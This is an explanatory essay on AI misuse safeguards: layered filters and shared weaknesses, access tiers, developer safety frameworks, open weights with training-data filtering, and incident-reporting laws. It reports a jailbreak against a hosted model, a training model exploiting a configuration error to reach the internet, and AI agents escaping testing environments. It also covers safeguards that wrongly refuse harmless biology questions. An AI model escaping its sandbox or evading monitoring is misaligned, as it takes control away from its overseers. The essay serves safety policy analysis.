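In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, its safeguards refuse 95 percent of them, and later removal prevents 30 percent of the exposure to the outputs that get through. The 30 percent figure is about the highest that the Facebook studies found. The table gives the remaining harm, where one unit is the harm from an output that is never removed.

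| | Without refusal | With refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Without removal | 1,000 | 50 |
| With removal | 700 | 35 |

Without refusal, removal would have to prevent 96.5 percent of exposure to bring the total down to 35. With a good filter in place, removal prevents the equivalent of 15 outputs instead of 300, though platforms still need it for pictures made with other tools. For weapon instructions, bans and cautious suppliers would have to replace removal, and nobody has measured how much they prevent.

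In general, if N harmful requests meet k layers of safeguards and layer i misses a share mᵢ, the number that gets past all of them is

N × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ,

provided that the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10 percent would then let through one request in 1,000.

Safeguard layers often share weaknesses. Suppose that 3 percent of harmful requests use a disguise that defeats all three layers of a system, and that each layer misses about 7 percent of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10 percent overall, and testing the layers separately would not reveal the shared weakness. About 30 harmful requests in 1,000 would get through all three layers, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if the layers failed independently.

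| Safeguards | Requests that get through, independent failures | Requests that get through, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 100 | 100 |
| Two layers | 10 | 35 |
| Three layers | 1 | 30 |
| Four layers | 0.1 | 30 |
| Three layers and a different check that catches half | 0.5 | 15 |

When safeguards share a weakness, adding a fourth layer of the same kind helps very little, while adding a much cruder check that the disguise doesn't affect halves the harm. A developer should therefore look for safeguards that use different evidence. A filter that reads one exchange at a time may miss someone who has split a project into innocent-looking questions, but an investigator who compares several accounts could notice the pattern. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers for such searches after releasing a model, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*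 (2026).

A safeguard also cannot catch harmful requests in conversations it doesn't check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon, but the classifiers could not have caught any who did. Even a small gap in coverage matters, because if a classifier checks 90 percent of harmful requests and stops 95 percent of those, it misses 14.5 percent overall, nearly three times the 5 percent its test results suggest.

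Bans make filters more effective by limiting how often someone can try. If the safeguards together let through one attempt in 1,000, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of success. If the developer closes his account after five attempts, his chance falls to 0.5 percent. If he can open 20 accounts and make five attempts on each, it rises to about 10 percent, which is one reason for developers to verify who their users are.

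### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available because it has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards there.

When a safeguard flags a question to Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. With this fallback, an honest user who is wrongly flagged loses less. In the earlier example with B = 1, H = 1,000 and no remedies, the developer should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 0.1 percent. If the weaker model preserves 80 percent of the benefit for an honest user, B falls to 0.2, and the developer can flag requests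 when the chance of harm is above about 0.02 percent. This works only if the weaker model can't do the same harm or refuses to.

Vetting users changes p, the chance that a request is harmful. An advanced question about a virus may be too risky to answer for an anonymous account but quite safe to answer for a laboratory whose work the developer has checked. This helps the chemists and biologists who otherwise receive most of the false refusals. But a dishonest employee or a thief with a researcher's password would also meet fewer safeguards. Vetting helps only people who can apply for it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only certain US organisations had access to Mythos when version 5.1 came out in September 2026. A vaccine researcher in Brazil would therefore have had to use the weaker model.

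The safeguards on Fable have become less intrusive. When the first version came out in June, they intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. By September, the biology safeguards intervened 85 percent less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions, and the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60 percent less often per session. Part of the cybersecurity reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for flaws in software, though Anthropic still blocks requests to write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. This distinction is reasonable because defenders have to find a flaw before anyone can patch it, although attackers have to find flaws too.

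Investigating misuse also requires records. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is introducing an option for business customers to store the data themselves while automated monitoring continues. Under this option, the customer conducts any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but the review could fail if the customer's managers are responsible for the misuse.

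### Severity and reversibility in the developers' frameworks

Developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

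Reversibility helps determine which dangers OpenAI's framework covers. A danger must meet several conditions, including that the harm would be severe and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fake nude is hard to remedy but falls far below that level, so other policies have to protect against it.

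In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company had rated both its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges the safeguards by stage. Researchers first use a new model in an isolated environment without live internet access. Once its behaviour has been tested, employees use it in their ordinary work, and the public gets access last. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move. This follows the reasoning of Arrow and Fisher, since the company learns about the model while fewer people can misuse it and can still decide against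 release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards.

An incident in September shows how one layer can compensate for another. A model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. As with the removal of images, the human response took longer than the automated detection. OpenAI's current system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The danger in this case came from the model's own conduct, but stopping a harmful user would also require both detection and a quick response.

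Anthropic gives reversibility a similar role. In a policy proposal, it recommends legal duties to address risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research. It chose these four because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse, and plausible in the near term. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in its section on harm the company's own models could cause by pursuing unintended aims.

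Anthropic's main framework separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to certain protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also recommends that every developer of a sufficiently capable model make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet this standard alone. A company that holds back when its rivals don't may lose customers without preventing much harm. This reason for not acting alone is weakest for pandemics, because preventing even a small chance of one can justify losing considerable business.

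The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could increase the risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that reaches such a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The framework also requires strong security for the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards.

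### Publishing the weights

A developer that hosts a model can correct a mistake after release. Fable 5 became unavailable soon after its June launch, when a jailbreak prompted US export controls. It returned by 1 July with a new classifier that stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The classifier couldn't retract answers people had already obtained, but it did protect against later attempts.

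Nobody could have corrected a published model in this way, because the developer has no control over downloaded copies, and users can train them to stop refusing. Publication is therefore the most extreme kind of shared weakness, since it removes all the hosted layers at once. It is also irreversible in itself, even before anyone asks the model for something harmful, whereas a developer that hosts a model can still publish it later.

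Hosting a model doesn't completely prevent its abilities from spreading, because a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says people often do this with thousands of fake accounts and can then release the resulting models without adequate safeguards.

Some protection can survive a model's publication if the developer builds it into the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping dangerous text out of a model's training data would make it safer. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents that might help with biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents and a classifier judged them. This filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

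The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats but equally well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering, as an attacker would, by training the models on the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods applied after training could resist. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a user with the right documents or a search tool might get around the filtering. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a much more capable one might infer some of what its developer had removed.

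Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so filtering offset only about a sixth of the increase.

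A likely reason is that breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, which Moonshot wanted its model to learn. Detailed facts about a pathogen appear in far fewer documents, and most programmers never need them. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so it had only twelve days in between to learn how people would misuse the model.

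### The case for openness

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should look at marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. They found that research at the time was too weak to establish this risk for most kinds of misuse.

Open models also have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can take one apart or try to corrupt it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with theirs. A small security firm can use one without persuading a US company that it deserves access, a benefit that is hard to dismiss given that Mythos 5.1 is restricted to US organisations.

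One reply is that marginal risk grows with a model's ability. The evidence from 2024 concerned much weaker models, and a model that corrects a user's mistakes and plans the next steps offers more help than a library does. Another is that most of the benefits of openness survive a six-month delay, while the harm from publishing too early may be irreparable. But a delay helps only if the developer learns something from it, and it prevents little once someone else has published an equally capable model. Restraint therefore matters most for the first model that crosses a dangerous threshold.

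The balance also differs between subjects. An open model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it can also help thousands of small defenders patch their systems. Defenders have no comparable way to protect the public from a new disease within days. This favours filtering the most dangerous biological knowledge out of capable models before publishing them, and offering that knowledge only to vetted users through hosted models. Some honest biologists would lose the chance to work privately, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of a pandemic.

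### Reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

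A report can reduce harm that is still spreading. If infections in an outbreak doubled every three days, they would double once in 72 hours but grow 32-fold in 15 days, so California's 24-hour rule would be essential. When the harm is already complete, a report mainly helps prevent the next incident. Other developers' filters may have the same weakness, and officials who receive reports from several companies can notice a pattern that no single company could see. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year, which may be too slow for a jailbreak that works on several models.

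California's law covers only a narrow range of failures. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A fake nude falls far below that threshold. The 11 months without classifiers on contractors' chats probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident either, because nobody is known to have been harmed, although other developers could learn a lot from what happened.

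Companies can disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to EconoTimes. The company would still decide which of its failures to make public. States can also ask a court to order safeguards. California did so in November, when it sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents had escaped from testing environments.

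Every reporting deadline depends on someone discovering the incident. A developer that hosts its model can search its logs for signs of misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with their own copies and may first learn of an attack from the news.
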